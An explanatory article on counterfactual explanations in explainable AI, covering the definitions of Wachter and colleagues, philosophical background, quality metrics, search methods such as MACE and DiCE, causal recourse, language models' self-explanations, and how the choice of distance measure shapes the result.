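# Counterfactual explanations of image and tabular classifiers: smallest changes, multiple causes and the limits of local explanation

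## What a counterfactual explanation of a classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision shows how the input would have to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise. For example, if a bank's scoring program refuses an applicant a loan, the explanation could give an income at which she would have got it. If a program labels a photograph "crow", the explanation could be an altered version that the program labels "magpie". Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people.

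A classifier is a function. It takes in a list of values, one for each feature: income, years in the present job and number of open loans for a credit application, or the brightness of every pixel for a photograph. It returns a score for each class, and a rule turns the scores into a decision, usually by picking the class with the highest score or, where there are only two classes, by comparing a single score with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Take an invented lender whose classifier computes

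score = income in thousands of pounds + 3 × years in present job − 6 × number of open loans

and grants the loan at 45 or above. An applicant with an income of £30,000, two years in her job and one open loan scores 30 + 6 − 6 = 30, so the lender refuses her. The decision boundary here consists of all the combinations that score exactly 45.

### The form of the statement

Most current work starts from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an article on automated decisions and the European Union's data-protection law. Martens and Provost had already looked, in 2013, for words whose removal would change a document's class. Wachter and colleagues argue that people subject to an automated decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a better one next time, and that they can do all of this without seeing inside the model.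 Seeing inside would rarely help them, since even the small neural network trained for the article to predict law students' grades from three inputs has 941 weights.

In their example, a bank tells a loan applicant that it refused her because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation says that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had had certain other values and every other variable had stayed the same. The invented lender fits the example, since an income of £45,000 raises the applicant's score to exactly 45.

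A statement of this form gives replacement values, as nearly all existing methods do. A counterfactual can instead name only the actual values that would have to change. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) treat this as a separate type with a stricter condition: every alternative to the named values must lead to another class. "If your income had not been £30,000, you would have got the loan" fails this condition because the lender still refuses at £31,000.

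Many such statements are true of the same refusal, since many different changes to the values would cross the boundary. Wachter and colleagues say an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. They add that several different explanations may help a person more than the single smallest one, which might require changing something she cannot alter.

### Why this class and not another

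"Why did the bank refuse me?" and "Why did it not accept me?" call for different answers. To answer the first, we need the factors behind the decision. Attribution methods identify them by scoring each feature's contribution to one prediction. LIME generates artificial inputs around the real one, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear equation whose coefficients are the scores. SHAP computes the scores from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. A saliency map lays such scores over an image, so that the brightest pixels are those that matter most to the class score.

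Counterfactual explanations answer the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the contrast case. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, draws on his earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He considers its most important finding to be that people ask this question rather than "why P?", though they often leave Q unspoken. For example, when a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

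Which features an explanation should mention depends on the contrast case. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture as a crow. A good attribution highlights the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list is useless to someone who asks why the bird is a crow and not a magpie, because magpies have beaks and feathers too. As Miller points out, the useful answer is that a magpie has white colouring and a larger wingspan. When there are only two classes, as in lending, the contrast is always the other class, but with a thousand classes somebody has to choose it, and a different choice calls for a different change to the same picture.

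Miller also complains that most methods for answering "why not" questions don't explicitly use the difference between the fact and the contrast case. This hardly matters in the loan example, where the difference is a single number, but it matters more when the explanation is a second photograph.

### The closest possible world

The phrase "as little as possible" has a history in philosophy. David Lewis opened his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. On his reading, quoted in Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), this sentence is true if kangaroos topple over in all the states of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resemble ours as closely as that permits. A world where tailless kangaroos get around on crutches doesn't count because it is too unlike ours.

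This reading explains why a true counterfactual can become false when someone adds a condition to its "if" clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that would have lit if struck, but would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Similarly, the invented lender's classifier would have accepted the applicant at £45,000, but not at £45,000 with a second open loan, which brings her score back down to 39. So a counterfactual explanation holds only for the change it states, with everything else kept the same.

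For a classifier, a "world" is a list of feature values, and closeness is a distance between two lists. This lets a computer search for the closest world in Lewis's sense, but leaves open which distance to use. The philosopher W. V. Quine had asked whether Caesar, in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Lewis took such pairs to show that the relevant possibilities depend on the speaker's context and purposes. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated measures of distance between worlds without reaching a consensus, and they leave the choice to the particular case.

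### Dependence in the model and causes in the world

"If your income had been £45,000" can mean that the income field had contained 45,000, or that the applicant had actually earned that much. Under the first reading, we can find out what the classifier would decide by changing the entry and running it again. The second reading concerns her life, where features do not change one at a time. If she gets to £45,000 by changing employers, her years in her present job drop from two to zero, her score comes to 39, and the lender refuses her again.

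Wachter and colleagues define counterfactual explanations as claims about what a classifier's output depends on. Their definition adapts a condition from the theory of knowledge. If someone would not believe *p* were *q* false, then *q* explains the belief, whether or not *q* has anything to do with *p*. For example, if someone trusts a stranger because he is a Capricorn, his birthday explains the trust but has no bearing on whether he deserves it. Similarly, a classifier may depend on a feature that has no effect on whether people repay their loans, and a counterfactual explanation will correctly describe that dependence.

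The article gives reasons for not using a causal model of the world. Such models are hard to build and hard to explain to a lay person. Explanations can also help people find mistakes in their records, and for that purpose it is right to change one entry and leave the others fixed, since mistyping someone's income doesn't change how long they have been employed. The same explanation is less reliable as advice on what to do next. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare the two fields that work with counterfactuals, causal inference and explainable AI, and find that they share a core idea but differ in key ways in how they use and interpret it.

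### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

Researchers judge counterfactual explanations mainly by four properties. The table shows how five possible changes for the refused applicant rate on each. Distance in the table is the sum of the changes, counting £5,000 of income, one year in the job and one open loan as one unit each.

| Change | New score | Valid? | Distance | Features changed | Could it occur? |
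|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income to £40,000 | 40 | no | 2.0 | 1 | yes |
| Open loans to −1.5 | 45 | yes | 2.5 | 1 | no |
| Income to £39,000, open loans to 0 | 45 | yes | 2.8 | 2 | yes |
| Income to £45,000 | 45 | yes | 3.0 | 1 | yes |
| Years in job to 7 | 45 | yes | 5.0 | 1 | yes |

Validity means that the changed input receives the other class. The first row fails this test, so it is not a counterfactual explanation. For a method run on many cases, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines validity as the share of people for whom the method reaches the desired outcome.

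Proximity is how near the changed input lies to the original under a stated distance measure. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses the sum of the absolute differences, |*x*₁ − *x*′₁| + |*x*₂ − *x*′₂| + …. The distance column uses a version of this sum with units attached. Which valid change is nearest depends on those units. If £10,000 counted as one unit instead of £5,000, the raise to £45,000 would become the nearest, at a distance of 1.5.

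Sparsity is how few features change. The third row is nearer than the fourth, but it requires the applicant to change two features. Some studies report the number of changed features and others the fraction; lower is better for both.

Plausibility is how closely the changed input resembles cases that could occur. The second row is valid, changes one feature and is the nearest of the valid rows, but a person cannot have minus one and a half loans. A search that uses only the formula and the distance will still return it. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem in their law student example, where the search gave fractional and negative values to a feature that could only be 0 or 1. They remark that it is at least as important for a solution to come from a *possible* world as from a close one.

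Plausibility is also the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on what real cases look like, which can't be learned from the classifier alone. The 2026 papers use different stand-ins for it, which need not agree with one another. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* measures the changed input's average distance to the nearest training examples and also checks whether two separately trained classifiers agree on the new class. *Fair Recourse for All* takes a neural network trained to restore corrupted examples and measures its error in reconstructing the changed input. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, fit a statistical model of the data's distribution and calculate how probable the changed input is under it.

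Outside toy cases, the four properties also conflict with one another. Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. Some of the methods that stayed closest to the original input could produce counterfactuals in regions where real cases are rare, and a different set of methods changed the fewest features.

### Woodward's demand for a general relation

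A counterfactual explanation with all four properties still gives the applicant only one fact about the lender beyond the refusal, which is that £45,000 would have been enough. It doesn't show her that another year in her job would raise her score as much as £3,000 of income, or what paying off her loan would do.

According to the philosopher James Woodward, that falls short of an explanation. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give explanations a standard form. An explanation states the actual values of some variables, *X*₁ = *x*₁, …, *Xₙ* = *xₙ*, and a general relation *Y* = *g*(*X*₁, …, *Xₙ*), which together imply the outcome *Y* = *y*. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser through a linear equation, *Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*, where *U* covers unknown errors. The equation explains the plant's height, if only shallowly,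 because it correctly predicts what the height would have been with different amounts of water or fertiliser, even though it is not a law of nature. The "if" clause of such a counterfactual describes an intervention, an idealised experiment that sets the *X* variables and affects *Y* only through them, so the account doesn't need Lewis's ranking of worlds by similarity.

The relation must also hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. A formula that is right only at a few scattered points explains nothing, and Hitchcock and Woodward compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. The relation may fail outside the neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a spring, which follows Hooke's law until it stretches so far that it breaks.

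White and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, apply this demand to the work of Wachter and colleagues. A bank has refused a loan to Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. It would have lent to him if he earned $35,000, or if he earned $33,000 and had been employed for more than five years. Suppose the classifier put his probability of default at 0.75. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that the two counterfactuals have some explanatory value, but argue that they do not show what each feature contributed to the 0.75, or how the features interact. For example, years of employment might count only for people who earn less than $34,000. An equation could show this if it covered at least the region between Mr Jones's actual values and the points where the decision changes. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes the same criticism and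 calls for a causal equation, or a system of them, alongside the counterfactuals. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, likewise holds that an explanation consists of a generalisation that shows what happens in counterfactual cases.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out the general relation. They wanted to give the least information that could change a decision, in a form that takes no effort to understand. They also distrusted simple local equations, which can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the explanation is for. An applicant checking whether she was refused a loan because of a mistyped income needs one counterfactual and no equation. If she is deciding whether to wait a year or pay off a debt, she needs to know how her score changes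 with each.

A classifier trivially satisfies Woodward's form, since it is itself a function *g* that gives the right output for every input, but it is usually far too long for anyone to understand. Any equation short enough to read will be an approximation, so someone has to measure its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the classifier's outputs. A single counterfactual does not need this check, because running the classifier once shows whether the counterfactual is true.

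## Searching for the smallest change in tabular data

A classifier computes decisions from inputs but does not compute inputs from decisions, so a program has to search for the nearest input that gets a different decision. Amgoud and Cooper observe that the vast majority of methods look for the closest such input and differ mainly in how they define closeness. Some methods can prove that no smaller change exists. Others return a change that works but may be larger than necessary, and some can fail to return one.

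### Descending towards the boundary

Wachter and colleagues adapt the procedure that trains a neural network. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the labels. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the changed one, *f*(*x′*) the classifier's score for it, *y′* the score we want, and *d* whichever distance measure we have chosen. The first term is a penalty for missing the target score and the second a penalty for moving away from the original. The number *λ* sets how much the first counts against the second. Taking the maximum over *λ* rules out any *x′* that misses the target, because a large enough *λ* makes its penalty as large as we like.

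In practice, the program starts with some value of *λ*, finds the best *x′*, raises *λ* and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the invented lender, suppose only income may change, £5,000 counts as one unit of distance, and the target is 45. If income rises by Δ thousand pounds, the program minimises *λ*(15 − Δ)² + Δ/5. The solution is Δ = 15 − 1/(10*λ*), or zero if that is negative.

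| *λ* | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | £30,000 | 30 |
| 0.01 | £35,000 | 35 |
| 0.1 | £44,000 | 44 |
| 1 | £44,900 | 44.9 |

At the smallest *λ*, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best choice is to leave the input unchanged. As *λ* grows, the income approaches £45,000 but never reaches it, and the lender would still refuse at £44,900. Someone therefore has to decide how close is close enough and then check that the class has changed. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give women in a diabetes dataset a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they reported had scores of 0.51.

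The lender's score is a straight line, so the search is easy. A neural network's score can rise and fall many times as the input changes, so the quantity to minimise has many local minima, points lower than their surroundings but not necessarily the lowest overall. Wachter and colleagues use ADAM, a standard training algorithm that repeatedly moves the input a short way downhill and can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest. They therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other minima can serve as alternative explanations. More restarts improve the odds of finding the nearest counterfactual, but there is never proof that it has been found. The method also needs a slope to follow, which a decision tree doesn't have because its output stays flat and then jumps.

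Features that can take only certain values need separate treatment. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search gave it values like 0.3 and −0.4. Restricting race to the range from 0 to 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data. For one black student with an entrance exam score of 28.0, the resulting explanation was that the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. This method takes two runs for one yes-or-no feature, but would take 1,024 for ten.

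### Proving that nothing smaller will do

For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the invented lender does, a search can be guaranteed to find the smallest change. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) study recourse, a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that she can act on. The user lists the values that each feature may take and assigns each value a penalty. The method represents every permitted value with a yes-or-no variable and finds the selection, with one value per feature, that passes the threshold with the lowest total penalty.

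This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can discard large groups of combinations without trying each one, and they stop when they have found the smallest change that works or proved that none does. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the search took less than a tenth of a second per person.

Gradient descent cannot prove that no change works, because a failed search may have missed one that does. Suppose the refused applicant could earn at most £38,000 and could pay off her existing loan, but could not wait another year. Her best possible score would be 38 + 6 − 0 = 44, so no change within those limits would get her application approved.

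Ustun and colleagues use such proofs to audit whole models. They trained several credit models on data from 30,000 people, varying how strongly the training favored using few features. The error rate hardly changed, but the models with the fewest features left some people with no way of being accepted. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. Recording only recent defaults would solve the problem.

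In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) extend proofs of this kind to decision trees, random forests and small neural networks. Their program, MACE, rewrites the classifier as a logical formula. For example, many neural networks contain units that pass on a positive input *z* unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The formula for such a unit is "(output = *z* and *z* ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and *z* < 0)". MACE joins the formulas for all the units and adds the conditions that the class is different and that the distance from the original is at most *δ*. A logical solver then either returns an input that meets every condition or proves that none exists.

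To find the nearest counterfactual, MACE repeats the query with different values of *δ*. Distances run from 0 to 1, so it begins with 0.5. If the solver finds a counterfactual, MACE tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten are enough to get within 0.001 of the smallest possible distance. MACE returns a counterfactual and a lower bound, a distance within which no counterfactual exists.

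Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets about income, credit and bail, with 500 unfavourable predictions for each model. It found a counterfactual every time. They compared these counterfactuals with the nearest person in the data who had received the other decision. On the income data, MACE's counterfactuals were on average 47% to 93% nearer than that person, depending on the model and the distance measure. On the bail data they were only 1% to 8% nearer, so a simple lookup did almost as well there. The neural networks in these tests had just two hidden layers of ten units each. Running time depends on the solver, and Karimi and colleagues left larger models to future work.

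### How hard the problem is

Some of this difficulty comes from the problem itself rather than the particular program. The clearest results concern *k*-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the majority class among the *k* most similar training cases. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to determine whether an input to such a classifier has a counterfactual within a given distance.

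How quickly a program can find the smallest change for a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the distance measure. With ordinary straight-line distance, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data, as long as *k*, the number of neighbours, stays fixed. When *k* = 1, the points nearer to one accepted case than to any refused case form a region with flat sides, and a program can easily find the point in that region closest to the original input. It can repeat this for every accepted case and keep the closest point overall. For larger *k* it has to go through groups of cases, and the number of groups grows quickly with *k*.

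If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences, the sides of these regions can bend, and the problem becomes NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can become impractically slow as the problem grows. The problem is also NP-complete for yes-or-no features when distance is the number of features changed. Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted sum of absolute differences because it tends to change few features, which makes explanations simpler, but it also makes the search harder here.

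NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real data can be much easier to handle. For *k* = 1, Barceló and colleagues used integer programming and logical solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. In one example, they found that the smallest change that made the classifier label a handwritten 4 as a 9 was flipping 13 of the image's 784 pixels.

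### Starting from a real case

*DisCERN* (Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2021) can avoid most of the search by starting from the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case in the data that belongs to the other class. It then copies that neighbour's values into the original input one feature at a time, beginning with the features that LIME or SHAP scores highest, and stops as soon as the class changes.

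Suppose the refused applicant's nearest unlike neighbour earns £42,000, has been in his job for five years and has no loans. His score is 57. Copying his income brings her score to 42, which is not enough. Copying his years in the job as well brings it to 51, and the lender accepts her with her one open loan unchanged.

This always produces a valid counterfactual if the classifier itself puts the neighbour in the other class, because in the worst case the program copies all of the neighbour's values. It also works for any classifier that we can run. Wiratunga and colleagues used it on forests of 500 decision trees, where there is no slope to follow. However, it doesn't guarantee the smallest change. The applicant in the example overshoots the threshold by six points because the program never tests values between the applicant's and the neighbour's. The mixture of two people's values may also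 describe somebody who could not exist, even though each value comes from a real person. White and d'Avila Garcez narrow the search differently, by varying one feature at a time.

### Several answers at once

One answer may be useless to the person who receives it, so several methods produce a set. Exact methods can do this by running again with an added condition. Ustun and colleagues forbid the combination of features that the last answer changed, which gives a list of the smallest changes for different combinations. Karimi and colleagues similarly constrained MACE to avoid its earlier answers for a man who was predicted to default on his loan. His last bill was $370 and his last payment $40. The prediction would change if he paid $1,448, or cleared the bill and paid $1,241, or cleared the bill, paid $390 and documented a graduate degree.

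Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for the whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, looks for *k* counterfactuals *c*₁, …, *cₖ* that minimise

(1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*cᵢ*), *y*) + (*λ*₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*cᵢ*, *x*) − *λ*₂ det(**K**)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the objective of Wachter and colleagues, but are averaged over the set. DiCE's penalty yloss drops to zero once the score is safely past the threshold of 0.5, whereas their squared error keeps pulling the score towards 1, which leads to needlessly large changes.

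The third term rewards diversity. **K** is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entries are 1/(1 + *d*(*cᵢ*, *cⱼ*)), so they are larger for more similar pairs. For two counterfactuals a distance *d* apart, the determinant det(**K**) is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)². It is 0 if the two are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart and about 0.94 if they are three units apart. Separating near-duplicates therefore increases the determinant much more than moving distant counterfactuals further apart.

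DiCE minimises this sum by gradient descent, taking up to 5,000 steps from random starting points, so it is not guaranteed to find the minimum. The formula does not limit how many features change, but the program can afterwards reduce the number by undoing small changes one by one, as long as the classifier still predicts the new class.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets. Almost all its answers were valid and distinct, even when ten were requested per person. For neural networks, searches without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures as more answers were requested, and on the bail data none of them could find more than six answers for anyone. The tradeoff for DiCE's diversity was that its answers generally lay further from the original than those of the other searches.

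### What may change, and what changes with it

One of DiCE's inputs was an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, whom the classifier predicted would earn no more than $50,000. The first of the four counterfactuals DiCE generated for her was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. This counterfactual is valid and tells us something about the classifier, but the woman can't act on it.

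All the methods that optimise a formula can take constraints that exclude such answers. A user can fix a feature such as race, let age and education only increase, or cap income at a realistic level. When Karimi and colleagues explained a random forest trained on the income data, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences, the nearest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20% of cases, and many of the changes they saw made people younger. Forbidding any change of age doubled the average distance to the nearest counterfactual for those people, which suggests that the forest depended heavily on age.

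Constraints on single features do not capture how features change together. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice based on nearest counterfactuals can therefore recommend larger changes than necessary, or changes that do not work at all. In their main example, a lender grants a loan if salary plus five times savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Changing one feature at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, which brings her total to exactly $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

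Acting on a counterfactual can also fail to improve the prediction. If a counterfactual for a model of rice yields involves planting at a higher altitude, the field will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not improve at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the input it describes only if the changed features have no effect on any other features.

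Their alternative is to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input. This requires a causal model, a set of equations that say how each feature depends on others. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what is particular to this person. The applicant's savings are $25,000, and 30% of her salary is $22,500, so she has $2,500 that the equation does not account for.
2. Set the feature she acts on to its new value, here a salary of $85,000.
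3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Her savings become $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

In German credit data, for 50 people whom the models had classed as risky, actions taken directly from nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the easiest actions under one model and 65% more under another. For one man of 32, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years, while the causal method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The comparison assumes that the causal model, whose equations Karimi and colleagues fitted to the data by linear regression, is right. Under that model their method can never require more effort, so the experiment measures only the size of the gap. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes later work that makes weaker assumptions and calculates only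 bounds on the expected effect of an action.

Wachter and colleagues had already defended leaving out causal models when an applicant only wants to check her file for errors. They consider it sensible to treat such errors as independent of one another, and the sum of absolute differences matches this assumption. They grant that an accurate causal model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment that would move a patient out of a high-risk group. Karimi and colleagues accept that counterfactual explanations are useful for auditing data and models, but they reject the inference from "this input would have been accepted" to "do this and you will be accepted".

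### Recent comparisons of methods

Newer methods often train a generator in advance, so each counterfactual takes little time to produce. *PAR* (2026) compares one such generator with existing methods on three datasets about income and credit. Some methods that optimise each counterfactual separately reached slightly higher validity or found slightly closer counterfactuals, but they took much longer and sometimes gave less plausible results. The comparison is slightly uneven because it measures validity and plausibility on features grouped into intervals for PAR, but on raw values for the other methods.

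*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Its own method, DANCE, produced the most plausible counterfactuals. Methods that changed fewer features also tended to stay closer to the original case. There was a trade-off between diversity and plausibility, especially where features were strongly related, because varying one of these features independently of the others can produce an unlikely case.

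Averages can mislead when the methods being compared succeed for different people. *FlowCF* (2026), which introduces a generator for tables that mix numbers and categories, calculates distance and the share of changed features only over valid counterfactuals. This is reasonable, since the distance to a failed answer means little, but it makes a method that succeeds only for people close to the boundary appear to make very small changes. The MACE experiments avoided this problem by comparing distances only where both methods had found an answer for the same person.

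There is no agreed standard for such tests. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations of all kinds and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

### Language models that explain their own predictions

A language model can also act as a classifier if someone writes out a row of the table as a sentence and asks for a prediction. The user can then ask what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how well seven models answer this question, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

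Mayne and colleagues used three small tables, each containing every combination of two to four features. The first combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to describe 1,920 people, and a model predicted whether each earned more than $50,000. The other two were about house prices and heart disease. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every row, which gave them its complete decision boundary, so they knew exactly the smallest change that would switch each prediction. For each row, they asked the model to change the input so that its prediction would switch, and tested the changed input in a new conversation that did not include its earlier prediction.

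When the request did not specify the size of the change, the models' changes usually worked but were far too large. On the income table, 97% were valid on average. All of o3's answers were valid on all three tables, but on the heart disease table they overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of half the greatest distance in the table. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. Across all models and tables, only 2.9% of answers were the smallest change that would have worked.

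Mayne and colleagues then asked for the smallest change and explained how they would measure it. Average validity on the income table fell to 36%, because the models now made changes too small to switch their predictions. The share of exactly right answers rose to 14.9%, and no model got above 32% on any table. Further tests on Llama 3.3 70B alone gave the same pattern with three other distance measures and twenty rewordings of each request.

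The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests a likely cause of the failure. In 30 samples, the model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer for the changed house. It often reasoned as if the prediction came from another model that it could not consult. Instructions to predict its own behaviour raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic does not explain the failure, since o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials. Nor were the boundaries too unstable to find: when Mayne and colleagues reworded the prediction task in 50 ways for Llama, 91% of its invalid answers remained invalid under every wording.

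Results on other tasks vary widely. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, report that in one set-up between 19% and 84% of the models' changes were valid, depending on the model and which of two tasks it was given. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a strong correlation (0.87) between a model's size and how often its changes switch its own prediction, whereas Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability. The changes in the 2026 study also stayed close to the original input, but the study does not compare them with the smallest change that would have worked, so larger models may still be changing more than necessary. A user who needs the smallest change can treat the language model like any other classifier and have a separate program search for it, testing each candidate in a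 fresh conversation.

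## How the distance measure changes the explanation

Two lenders using the same classifier can give the same applicant different explanations if they measure distance differently. In their paper on *FOCUS*, a method for explaining ensembles of decision trees, Lucic and Haned (2019) point out that "smallest" has no single definition. For some tasks it matters more to change few features, and for others to keep each change small, however many features change.

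### Adding up the changes

Let δ₁, δ₂, … be the changes to the individual features. Four common measures combine them as follows:

- L0 is the number of features that change at all.
- L1, or Manhattan distance, is |δ₁| + |δ₂| + ….
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

Suppose a classifier approves applicants whose score, 2*a* + *b*, is at least 10. An applicant with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 has a score of 7, three points short. Each change in the table brings her score to exactly 10.

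| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* up by 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| *b* up by 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| *a* up by 1.2, *b* up by 0.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| *a* and *b* both up by 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

Under L1, the nearest counterfactual raises *a* alone. Raising either feature by one unit adds the same distance, but a unit of *a* adds two points to the score and a unit of *b* adds only one, so raising *b* at all would make the total change larger than necessary.

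Under L2, one large change counts as a greater distance than several small ones with the same total, because the formula squares each change before adding. The shortest line from the applicant to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes in *a* and *b* are proportional to their weights, here 2 to 1. If *b* rises by *t* and *a* by 2*t*, the score rises by 5*t*. This must equal 3 to reach the boundary, so *t* = 0.6.

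Under L∞, only the largest change counts. Raising *b* by as much as *a* adds nothing to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual raises both by the same amount *t*, where 2*t* + *t* = 3. L0 counts how many features change and ignores the size of each change, so raising *a* alone is as near as raising *b* alone, and raising *a* by 100 would be equally near.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a form of L1 for sparsity, and Lucic and Haned use L1 to minimise the share of features that change. Only L0 strictly minimises that share. L1 tends to give the same result, but it can still change several features when the boundary is curved. For one woman in the diabetes data, the L1 search by Wachter and colleagues changed both glucose and insulin levels. The same distinction applies to images, where *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) separates which pixels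 differ from how much they differ.

### Putting the features on one scale

All of these measures except L0 depend on units, as the example of the invented lender showed. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, or MAD, and then add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between its values and their median. For five people with incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000 and the MAD is £10,000. The standard deviation is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the richest person. If that person earned £50,000 instead, the standard deviation would drop to about £11,000, but the MAD would still be £10,000.

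Now suppose *a* has a MAD of 0.5 and *b* has a MAD of 2. Raising *a* by 1.5 is then a distance of 1.5/0.5 = 3, while raising *b* by 3 is a distance of 3/2 = 1.5. The nearest counterfactual switches from raising *a* to raising *b*, although neither the applicant nor the classifier has changed.

The example generalizes to any linear classifier with weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …. Suppose a person's score is *s* points short of the boundary. Changing feature *k* by MAD*ₖ* uses one unit of distance and moves the score by |*wₖ*| × MAD*ₖ*. Let *M* be the largest of these products. However we divide a total distance *D* among the features, the score moves by at most *D* × *M*, so crossing the boundary takes a distance of at least *s*/*M*. Changing only the feature with the largest product achieves this minimum. In the example, the products are 2 × 0.5 = 1 for *a* and 1 × 2 = 2 for *b*, so *b* changes. If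 a feature cannot move far enough, the one with the next largest product has to make up the rest.

The product of a feature's weight and its MAD does not depend on the feature's units. Converting thousands of pounds to pounds divides the weight by a thousand and multiplies the MAD by a thousand. The product is also the same for every applicant. So unless limits on the features prevent it, a lender that uses a linear classifier and this distance will tell every applicant it rejects to change the same feature, and only the amount will differ.

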